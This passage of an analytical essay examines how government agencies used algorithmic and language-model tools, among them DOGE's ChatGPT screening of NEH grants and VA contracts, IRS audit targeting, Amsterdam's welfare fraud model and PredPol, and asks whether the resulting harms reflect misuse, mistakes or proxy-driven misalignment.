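On 7 May 2026 McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds. DOGE's staff had no authority to choose which grants to end, because Congress had given power over NEH funding to the agency's chairperson. The terminations violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration. They also denied equal protection, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria. McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind the notices, but did not order it to pay out the money.

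The government said it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and cut discretionary spending. It argued that a newly elected administration may change an agency's priorities, that the state need not subsidise every kind of speech, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. It also said that the terminations promoted merit, ended preferential treatment and reduced waste. Asked under oath whether he regretted that people might have lost important income, Cavanaugh said no, because cutting the federal deficit was more important, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

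The government suggested that ChatGPT, rather than the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. Accepting that argument would have meant classifying the harm as something like a malfunction. McMahon rejected it because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason.

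This is a trial court's ruling, and appellate judges do not all seem to share its view of free speech. McMahon relied partly on a decision by a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, that treats DEI as a viewpoint. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges on another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, sounded doubtful about an Illinois nonprofit's challenge to cuts in its education grants and questioned whether the cuts were viewpoint discrimination at all. The finding that DOGE lacked authority does not depend on that dispute.

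### Contracts marked "munchable"

Also in 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, used language models to search for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA provides health care to military veterans. Lavingia called contracts it could do without "munchable". The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained his code and asked experts to review it.

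The prompt was longer than Fox's and had some of the same weaknesses. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reports that it opened by telling the model to describe who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. The prompt exempted systems for medical records and IT that directly supported patient care. beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts* reports that anything that did not directly support patient care counted as “munchable”, so the model marked a contract for internet service, which the department plainly needs. The prompt also told the model to cut DEI programmes but did not define DEI, The Independent reports.

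The model also made errors unrelated to definitions. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica's article as republished by Truthout. Lavingia had the model read the contracts, which often contained outdated information, instead of looking up the government's spending in its public database, as emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care* points out.

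Lavingia acknowledged flaws in the tool and partly blamed a lack of time. He said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. He also told ProPublica that he had only passed a list to VA employees and that nobody terminated a contract "without human review". Many people inside the department said they could not see who made the final decisions. ProPublica reports that Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 cancelled contracts. That figure covers the department's cancellations generally and does not measure what the tool caused.

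### Misreading an instruction and carrying out a bad one

A system misreads an instruction when the person who gave it, knowing the facts, would say the result was not what they meant. If they would say it was what they meant, the system carried out the instruction, and any fault is in the instruction. The system misread its instruction in the case of the internet contract, since presumably nobody wanted to disconnect the VA.

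Fox's testimony allows the same check for the NEH. Lawyers asked him whether he agreed with ChatGPT that the Colfax documentary was DEI. McMahon quotes him as agreeing because "It's focused on a singular race". He also defended the label on a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. In these cases ChatGPT gave its operator the answer he wanted. The Boston Pops answer looks more like a misreading, but Fox never corrected it, and a mistake that an official adopts without checking affects the grantee in the same way as a deliberate decision.

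Three things went wrong in these two cases, and a better model would have helped with them to very different degrees.

Fox's question was vague. A more careful model might have taken DEI in its ordinary sense and answered no for the Boston Pops and the Dutch house. It might also have asked what the term covered, although Fox's format didn't allow that. But a clear definition would not necessarily have helped the grantees. When a lawyer asked Fox how he decided what counted as a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". If he had put that in the prompt, the answers would have been more consistent, and more of them would have been openly based on race and sex.

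**The model had too little information.** Even an excellent model cannot assess an application it has not been given. It can answer that a two-sentence description is too short to judge, if the user allows that answer. An AI agent with access to the agency's files could have fetched the application itself. In the VA's case, a stronger model would probably have read the contract values correctly more often, but so would an ordinary lookup in the spending database.

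The NEH prompt left out something else, namely that a yes could cost somebody a grant. A librarian cataloguing research could lawfully put the same question to ChatGPT. What made it unlawful was DOGE's use of the answer, and no amount of skill at reading would have revealed that use from the prompt. (Whether a model that did know should refuse is a separate matter.)

**More accurate answers would not have made the terminations lawful.** McMahon contrasts the two veterans' projects to show that DOGE treated people differently by race. But both answers are defensible as replies to Fox's question. In ordinary usage, a programme honouring an ethnic minority's military service has something to do with DEI, while one for veterans in general does not. A perfect model would probably have given the same two answers. McMahon also held that the labels' accuracy made no difference, because DOGE ended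 the grants for what it thought they expressed. With a better model, the whaling museum and the metalwork museum would not have been on the DEI list, but the list would have been just as unconstitutional. A better model might also have made the problem harder to notice, since the silly answers make the process look so careless.

### Where misuse is a good description

Someone in control of the NEH terminations intended the harm. The aim was to cut off grants because of their subject matter, whereas the false debts in Robodebt were a by-product of a drive for savings. Fox and Cavanaugh may well have believed that the president's orders entitled them to do this, but they were careless about the limits of the agency's mandate. The orders applied only as far as the law allowed, and McMahon found no sign that either man had read the statute, which directed the NEH to support many of the subjects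 on their keyword list.

The system departed from what its operators wanted only in marginal cases, and its errors mostly favored the cancellations they were already pursuing. Correcting it would have taken some grants off the DEI list, but DOGE might have cancelled them anyway, since it cancelled many grants that had no DEI label. Replacing the operators would have made a much bigger difference, because a competent official acting in good faith would have read the statute and listened to McDonald. Some DEI grants would probably still have been cancelled, because the president's order would have remained in force and the agency's staff had started rating grants before DOGE arrived.

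Misuse fits the NEH case well, with two reservations. People who share the administration's view of DEI will not accept that the end was harmful, and the label then depends on the court's reading of the law. Monitoring for abusive prompts, the usual remedy for misuse, would also have failed, because a request to say whether a museum project relates to DEI does not look abusive.

The VA tool fits much less well. Nothing suggests that Lavingia wanted to deprive veterans of care, and the model made errors he would have wanted to avoid. Better data, clearer criteria and an engineer who knew the department would each have prevented some of them. Most experts who spoke to ProPublica thought that using off-the-shelf models with so little knowledge of how the VA works should have been ruled out. In the Google DeepMind researchers' terms, these errors are closer to mistakes than to misuse or misalignment.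 How much damage they did depended on whether the VA employees who received the list caught them.

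## Optimising a stand-in for the goal: tax audits and welfare fraud

Some of ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants were obviously silly. A failure is harder to see when a system scores well on the measure its operators chose, but that measure poorly reflects what they were supposed to achieve. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an agency uses in place of the goal that matters. The invented restaurant inspectorate used one when it tried to raise the share of visits that found a violation. Tax agencies do much the same when they count audits that find an error, because they cannot count "tax fairly collected".

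People usually call this danger Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The simpler version now in common use is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One reason is that people adapt. Taxpayers who knew what triggers an audit would avoid the trigger, which is why the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), keeps its selection rules confidential. But a proxy can also fail when nobody adapts, because the agency picks the cases that score highest on it.

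### Why the highest scores mislead

Let V be the true value of auditing a tax return, P the score the agency gives it, and e the error in that score, so that P = V + e. A return can score highly because V is large or because e is large, and the highest-scoring returns usually have some of both. An agency that audits only the top 1% is therefore selecting for large errors in its scores, and its audits will be worth less than the scores predicted.

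Suppose that e is pure noise, averaging zero and unrelated to V, and that both follow a bell curve. Then the expected value of auditing a return with score p is:

average V + (p − average P) × var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

Here var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity is spread. If V and e have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A return that scores $3,000 above the average is then worth, on average, only $1,500 more than the average return, and the other $1,500 is noise. The problem is limited, because the fraction can't fall below zero. High-scoring returns are therefore still worth more on average than low-scoring ones, and better data will shrink the noise.

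A systematic gap is worse. The score overrates some kinds of return and underrates others, so the errors don't cancel out over many cases. The fraction becomes (var(V) + cov(V, e)) / var(P), where cov(V, e) is negative if the score tends to underrate the most valuable returns. If this covariance is negative enough, the fraction drops below zero, and returns with higher scores tend to be less worth auditing.

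An invented example shows how easily this can happen.

| | Simple returns | Complex returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a return contains an error | 50% | 20% |
| Size of the error, if there is one | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected recovery per audit | $250 | $4,000 |
| Result of 1,000 audits | 500 errors, $250,000 | 200 errors, $4 million |

An agency that maximises the share of audits that find an error will audit only simple returns and collect a sixteenth of the money it could. Counting errors treats them all as equally valuable. If the agency in effect values each error at $2,000, a simple return scores $1,000 and a complex one $400. The gap e is then +$750 for simple returns and −$3,600 for complex ones. A better model of which returns contain errors would not help, because it would only steer auditors towards simple returns more reliably.

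Expected recovery is also a proxy, because it leaves out the legitimate aim of sparing honest taxpayers. Of the 1,000 complex audits, 800 would fall on people who had made no error, compared with 500 of the simple ones.

### Counting errors or counting dollars

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested this choice on real tax data. Ordinary audits are a poor guide to who underpays, because an agency mainly audits people it already suspects. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line, and the researchers had about 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. In this sample, the rate of underreporting rose with income, and the highest earners underreported the largest amounts. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million.

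The researchers compared models that predict whether someone has underpaid by at least $200 with models that predict the amount. Predicting the amount moved audits substantially towards high earners and raised more revenue. When they kept the yes-or-no question but used more flexible machine learning, the predictions became more accurate, but the audits fell even more heavily on people with low and middle incomes. This is the result to expect from the formula when the gap is systematic.

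When Black and colleagues maximised the return on each dollar the IRS spends, almost all the audits went to lower-income taxpayers, even with models that predicted dollar amounts. This happened because the IRS can audit these taxpayers cheaply by post. The calculation leaves out the burden an audit places on the taxpayer.

### Race and the tax credit audits

The largest racial gap that researchers have documented in US tax audits is in audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that about 31 million households receive. The amount depends on income and the number of children, and the rules on who may claim a child are complicated. The IRS usually audits claimants by post and, in most cases, withholds the refund until the audit ends.

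Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits of them. Their team included staff from the IRS and the Treasury. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in two ways:

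- They counted a taxpayer with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap, because the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same estimated probability.
- They fitted a straight line relating audits to the estimated probability. This tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighbourhoods are connected with audits for reasons other than race, such as income.

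The researchers checked the direction of both errors using about 2.5 million matched voter records from North Carolina, where voters had reported their own race. The true figure should therefore lie between the two estimates, which are that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Other years between 2010 and 2018 gave similar results.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap remained among claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

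To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. They kept the number of audits fixed and changed the selection criterion. Two of the simulations used the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, and two used a model's predictions. By the lower of the two estimates, the real audit rates in 2014 were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others.

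| Claimants selected for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Audits that find underreporting | Average underreporting found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tax underreported, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |
| Most tax underreported, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90% | $10,164 |
| Most credit overclaimed, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
| Most credit overclaimed, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89% | $5,952 |

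Looking for overclaimed credits produced a gap close to the real one, while looking for all unpaid tax reversed it. The two prediction models found some underreporting in almost the same share of audits, so an agency that tracked only its success rate could hardly tell them apart, even though one found about 70% more money per audit.

The gap changes direction because auditors find different mistakes under the two targets. A wrongly claimed child costs the Treasury at most the value of the credits, while hidden business income can be any size. Some EITC claimants have substantial business income but hide so much of it that they appear poor enough to qualify, and those who hide the most are disproportionately not Black. Errors about children are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, since someone living with an unmarried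 partner cannot claim the partner's child even when helping to support the child.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of who overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points, but it was 1.96. Uneven prediction errors probably account for some of the difference. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's details were missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% for others. The researchers could not publish details of the IRS's confidential model, so their simulations only approximate it.

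In these simulations, the racial gap depended more on which kind of error counted than on whether the target was the number of errors or the dollars involved, although the latter choice mattered so much for income. Switching from dollars to errors raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was all unpaid tax, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits, so that choice does not explain the racial gap either.

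### Why the IRS chose overclaimed credits

Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for the EITC to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. The political pressure has continued. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the IRS's improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. The law requires agencies to report such figures, but Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

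The cost of audits matters too. The IRS spent an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC claimant with substantial business income, and $23.09 on other EITC audits. At those costs, the agency in the invented example would recover about $10.80 for every dollar spent on either simple or complex returns. With $370,000, it could audit 1,000 complex returns or 16,000 simple ones and collect about $4 million either way. But auditing the simple returns would put about 8,000 people who had made no error through an audit, compared with 800 for the complex returns. Using the real data, Elzayn and colleagues estimate that pursuing all unpaid tax would raise the cost of EITC audits almost tenfold, and that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

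The IRS's measure of success was also flawed. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined the "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without a correction. Officials wanted a low rate, as a sign that they were leaving honest taxpayers alone. But when a taxpayer never answered the audit letters, the IRS withheld the refund and counted the case as a correction. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits chosen by its main selection program ended because the taxpayer did not reply.

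Suppose that out of 100 audits, 50 confirm an error, 20 find none and 30 get no reply. The no-change rate is 20%, but among people who replied it is 29%. Selecting more people who do not answer letters would lower the overall rate and make the program look better. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and the agency uses past results to plan new audits. IRS officials responded that earlier research had not suggested that many of the people who didn't reply were eligible for the credit. They also estimated that counting a missing reply as an error overstates noncompliance about equally for Black taxpayers and others. If that is right, the flaw makes the program look more accurate than it is but explains little of the racial gap.

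### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. He stressed that the IRS does not consider race when it selects returns, and said it was looking at whether to target broader tax issues instead of EITC overclaims. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer postal audits of refundable credits and said it had changed how its scoring used information about where children live.

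*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the division responsible for most EITC audits began 86,521 of them in 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two machine learning models. One of these models looks for doubtful business expenses on the returns of people claiming credits. Its trial would test the finding by Elzayn and colleagues that auditing more complex returns would yield more money with less disparity.

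Cutting the number of audits would not by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved its audit rates of 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, it would wrong fewer people but still audit Black claimants at almost three times the rate of others. When TIGTA reported, it was not known whether the new models narrow that ratio, and TIGTA criticised the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing it. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It had also accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the no-change rate without taxpayers who never responded, but GAO lists no confirmed action on any of them.

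How much of this lasts may depend on funding. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* (2024) warned that the reforms relied partly on money that Republicans planned to cut. Audits then brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. An agency short of experienced auditors has a reason to prefer cases that cost $23 each. In September, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused overwhelmingly on those two groups.

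### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tried, with good reason, to deal with bias before using a model. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families. The national government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Rotterdam had used a biased model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk since 2018, as van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) recount.

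Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications and labelled some as worth investigating. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, says the city wanted to stop unlawful payments and to investigate fewer people who were entitled to help. The model used 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and past benefits. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post, describes it as an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score.

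The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and trained staff not to trust the label too readily. Smart Check could not refuse anyone. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

Early tests still found bias, which The Digital Speaker reports was against migrants and men, and the city tried to remove it by reweighting the training data. Standard reweighting makes some past cases count more in training and others less, so that each group appears to have been flagged at the same rate. Suppose past investigators had flagged 60 of 100 migrants and 30 of 100 other applicants, or 45% overall. Each flagged migrant would then count as 0.75 of a case and each flagged non-migrant as 1.5, so that both groups appear to have a rate of 45%. The model can no longer gain accuracy by using other data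 to guess who is a migrant. But the method corrects only for the characteristics someone chose to balance, and only in the old data.

Smart Check processed live applications from April to July 2023. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. In June 2025 they published their investigation, led by Guo and Geiger (2025), as *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city scrapped the system after finding in the pilot that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to a copy of the investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Some biases remained, including one against women, and The Digital Speaker reports that the model now also unfairly flagged Dutch nationals.

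It isn't clear that a bad proxy caused this failure. The model learned from past applications that had needed further investigation, which is not the same as applications that were unlawful, so the proxy differed from the goal from the start. But the model may also have had too little information to predict well, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. Amsterdam did better than the IRS mainly because it tested the results against its own goals while the project was still a trial. The IRS had been using its main selection program since 2001 when outside researchers measured the racial gap. Scrapping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. The city's own analysis, done before the pilot results, had found that its caseworkers treated most groups less equally than the model did.

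### Is this simply misalignment?

Many AI researchers would call the IRS case a textbook example of misalignment because the system was optimised for a badly specified goal, and in the broad sense of the term they are right. The law requires the IRS to evaluate its employees on the fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers. The program fell short of that standard and also missed much unpaid tax.

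Most of the harm was not misalignment in the narrow sense, because the program looked for overclaimed credits, as the IRS wanted. The part of the gap that comes from uneven prediction errors fits the narrow sense better, since nobody at the agency wanted the program to flag fathers whose names were missing from a birth record. That part resembles the biased loan system that the Google DeepMind researchers count as misaligned. In the simulated figures, though, removing every prediction error would still leave more than half of the gap (1.08 of 1.96 percentage points), and the agency would have to change what it looks for to remove the rest.

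The IRS's stated goal was to select people for audit solely by their risk of noncompliance. Hiding business income is noncompliance too, so targeting overclaimed credits was too narrow for that goal, whatever one thinks about race. An official could reply that overclaimed credits were never a stand-in for anything, because Congress and the Treasury worry about improper payments and an agency may lawfully pursue them first. On this view, the IRS made a policy choice with an unwelcome side effect, and Goodhart's law does not apply. The reply has some force, because a measure is a proxy only in relation to some further purpose, but the IRS had stated a broader purpose.

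The officials who chose the target had no records of race, so they could not look up the disparity. But they did have the random audits, which would have shown how much unpaid tax the program was missing, and GAO had warned them in 2014 and 2016 that the no-change rate was hard to interpret. The IRS was careless about its measure for years, but this was far from misuse, because there is no sign that anyone wanted to single out Black taxpayers and the agency cut the audits within about a year of the study's publication. If it had read the study and carried on as before, it would have been in much the same position as the Australian officials who kept Robodebt running after the tribunal rulings.

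Replacing the operator would have prevented some of the harm, since Werfel reduced the audits without a change in the law. But auditing business owners instead takes more money and more experienced staff, which no commissioner can supply alone.

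## Police predictions trained on police activity

Researchers could measure the IRS's errors because the agency also audits a random sample of returns. Police departments have no comparable random sample. Nearly all the data on crime on a particular street comes from the police, and what they record depends on where they go and what they look for. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) gives an example from New York. After the city's police changed their strategy in the early 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose about twentyfold, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and it is very unlikely that public possession itself grew that much.

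Predictive policing software uses such records to forecast where crime will happen next, so that departments can send patrols there. One of the best-known products, PredPol, divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and ranks them for every shift. It borrows its method from research on earthquake aftershocks:

predicted risk in a box = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

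Here μ is the box's long-run rate, θ sets how much each recorded crime raises the risk, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. The formula does not include race or income, and it treats a burglary that a resident phoned in the same as an offence that an officer noticed on patrol. If the record includes offences that officers find themselves, each one raises the risk score of the box where the officers already were. Recorded crime is a proxy open to Goodhart's law, like the IRS's error counts, but here the police change the measure by acting on it.

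### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of the recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record. Ideally, each district's share of the patrols would match its share of the actual crime.

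Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Each recorded crime is a ball in one of two colours, one for each district. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added.

Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The next recorded crime has a 60% chance of being in A, which would make A's share 61/101, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would make it 60/101. A's expected share is therefore 0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6, the same as before. Each later crime also leaves the expected share unchanged, so the record has no tendency to move towards 50:50.

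The share does drift in any single run. Its long-run value is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, which has a mean of 60% and falls between about 50% and 69% in 95 runs out of 100. If the record had started with only 6 and 4 crimes, the range would be about 30% to 86%, so chance finds on the first few patrols could permanently determine where the officer goes.

When the crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. If visits find a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although it has only 52.4% of the crime. This can take a long time. If the records start at 60:40, a rough calculation suggests that B's would catch up with A's only after about 6,800 more crimes had been recorded. That would take almost 180 years at one visit a day, or nearly two years at 100 visits a day. The drift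 is faster when the rates are further apart or when the program discards old records, as PredPol does. In simulations based on two Oakland districts, the model came to send every patrol to the busier one, which deserved 56.7% of them.

Residents also report crimes, and they can do so when no officer is nearby. The equations of Ensign and colleagues give these long-run results:

| What goes on the record | Equal crime, record starts at 60:40 | Visits find crime 10% of the time in A, 11% in B |
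|---|---|---|
| Only crimes that patrols find | A gets 60% of patrols on average | B gets 100% |
| Patrols' finds and residents' reports, weighted equally | 50% each | B gets 53.6% |
| Only patrols' finds, with the proposed correction | 50% each | B gets 52.4% |

Accurate reports therefore remove most of the problem in this example. But Ensign and colleagues found that a simulated version of PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in its data.

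Their correction discounts what patrols find in the places they visit most. It keeps each find with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If patrols are split 60:40 between A and B, it keeps 40% of the officer's finds in A and 60% of those in B. The chance of adding a crime on a given day is then 0.24 times the district's crime rate in both places (0.6 × 0.4 in A and 0.4 × 0.6 in B). Residents' reports count in full. A department could do this without modifying the software, because only the input changes.

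The proof assumes that officers visiting a district find crime at its true rate. If officers stop twice as many people per visit in A and so record twice as many offences, the corrected record will settle at 67:33 even if the two districts have identical crime. The correction for mixed data also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and there is good evidence that they don't. Isaac cites survey research in which victims reported 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, with lower rates among non-white victims. Another study he cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers there beat a man named Frank Jude. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail if reporting is skewed.

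### The Oakland simulation

The urn model explained a result that Kristian Lum, a statistician, and William Isaac, a political scientist, had published in 2016. They wanted to compare PredPol's predictions with actual crime rather than recorded crime, and chose drug offences because health surveys estimate drug use without relying on police records. They built a synthetic population of Oakland from census data and used a national survey to estimate each resident's chance of having used illegal drugs.

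Estimated drug use was about equally common across the city, but drug arrests were clustered. In *Quantifying Injustice*, a column for the American Mathematical Society, Whitcher reports that some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside the clusters. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into PredPol's published algorithm and generated predictions for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the rate for white residents.

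These disparities arose because the algorithm reproduced the old pattern of enforcement. A feedback loop didn't cause them, because the patrols in that run added nothing to the record. Lum and Isaac tested the loop separately by adding a 20% chance that police would discover additional crimes in a targeted area. The algorithm then assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in the areas it had already chosen.

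Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, and that it used reports of crime rather than arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where the two researchers worked, that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that drug crime was only a test case for a general point. Isaac also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company could predict drug crime. Still, drug possession is close to a worst case for this kind of software, because there is no victim to call the police and the record consists largely of offenses that officers went looking for.

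### Tests on real streets

In a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, patrols received maps drawn up by either the algorithm or human analysts, chosen at random each day. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests under the two kinds of map. About twice as many arrests occurred in the areas marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, but arrests per crime were no higher because more crime occurred there.

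This is evidence against the fear that PredPol makes arrests more biased than human planning does, but much weaker evidence against the loop. The program learned from reported burglaries and car crime, so the extra arrests never went back into it, and the trial lasted under eight months in each division. The trial also could not show whether arrests were biased under both methods. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, and R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several authors of an earlier favourable study of the software had a financial stake in PredPol.

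The urn model leaves out the possibility that patrols prevent crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction that changed the list of crimes PredPol used in November 2019. The software kept generating boxes from the old list, so Jabri could compare boxes that police received with similar ones that they never saw. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. They also seemed to increase recorded traffic incidents, though that evidence is weaker. A program trained on burglary might therefore send police away from a box once they had deterred burglars, while one trained on traffic offences would keep sending them back. Jabri also found that patrolling the boxes widened the gap between Black and white arrest rates, even though the software was using serious crimes.

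*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), published by The Markup and Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 agencies. It reported that the fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there. The company called the data incomplete and erroneous but did not dispute that the reports were authentic. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so could real differences in crime or in reporting, and a count of predictions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

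Predictive software should also be compared with what police would do without it. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of staffing, crime type and reporting. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, in which departments map recent crimes and patrol the densest areas. Both methods developed feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight settings and found the most crime in seven. But Semsar and colleagues conclude that it amplified bias faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. By one of their measures, though, a map of the past month's crimes drifted fastest in most settings. When the programs used records of all crimes, they tended to send more police to white neighbourhoods,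 the opposite of the Oakland result.

### Border Patrol's tips to highway police

A prediction about a person can confirm itself much as a prediction about a place can. On 8 September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that the US Border Patrol runs Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. These teams pass information to local police, who then stop drivers.

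The best-documented case is Kyle Olson's. The Montana Highway Patrol stopped him in May, and during the criminal case that followed he received a Department of Homeland Security document in which a Border Patrol analyst, Matthew Phelps, described finding "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in law enforcement databases. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that Phelps also reviewed Olson's criminal history and sent the information to Sergeant James Beck, who stopped the car and gave an obstructed licence plate as the reason. Officers found marijuana, and prosecutors charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute. 404 Media identified teams in two Border Patrol sectors, Spokane and Laredo.

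Some commentary goes further than this evidence. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) describes bank records going in bulk into a computer that flags anything suspicious. That may be happening, but the published quotations from the document describe an analyst consulting databases, and mention neither an algorithm nor bulk collection. The evidence of an algorithm is firmer for a related Border Patrol programme. An Associated Press investigation, published by PBS as *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), found that software flags vehicles by their routes, using a network of licence-plate cameras. It is not publicly known whether the targeting teams use that software.

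Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told 404 Media that its work is "consistent with applicable law, policy, privacy protections, and oversight requirements" (quoted in Uncovered Investigates, *The Highway Tip Sheet*, 2026). CBP said that disclosing its data sources or targeting criteria could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public. A month later, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complained in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency had still not explained how it obtained the financial records.

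No public evidence shows that the results of these stops feed into later targeting, but if they did, they could mislead police. If 2% of drivers on a highway carry drugs, regardless of their finances, and police search 1,000 drivers who share some payment pattern, they will find about 20 carriers, all with that pattern. An analyst studying past seizures could easily conclude that the pattern identifies traffickers. Searching drivers without it would expose the error, as random patrols would in the urn model.

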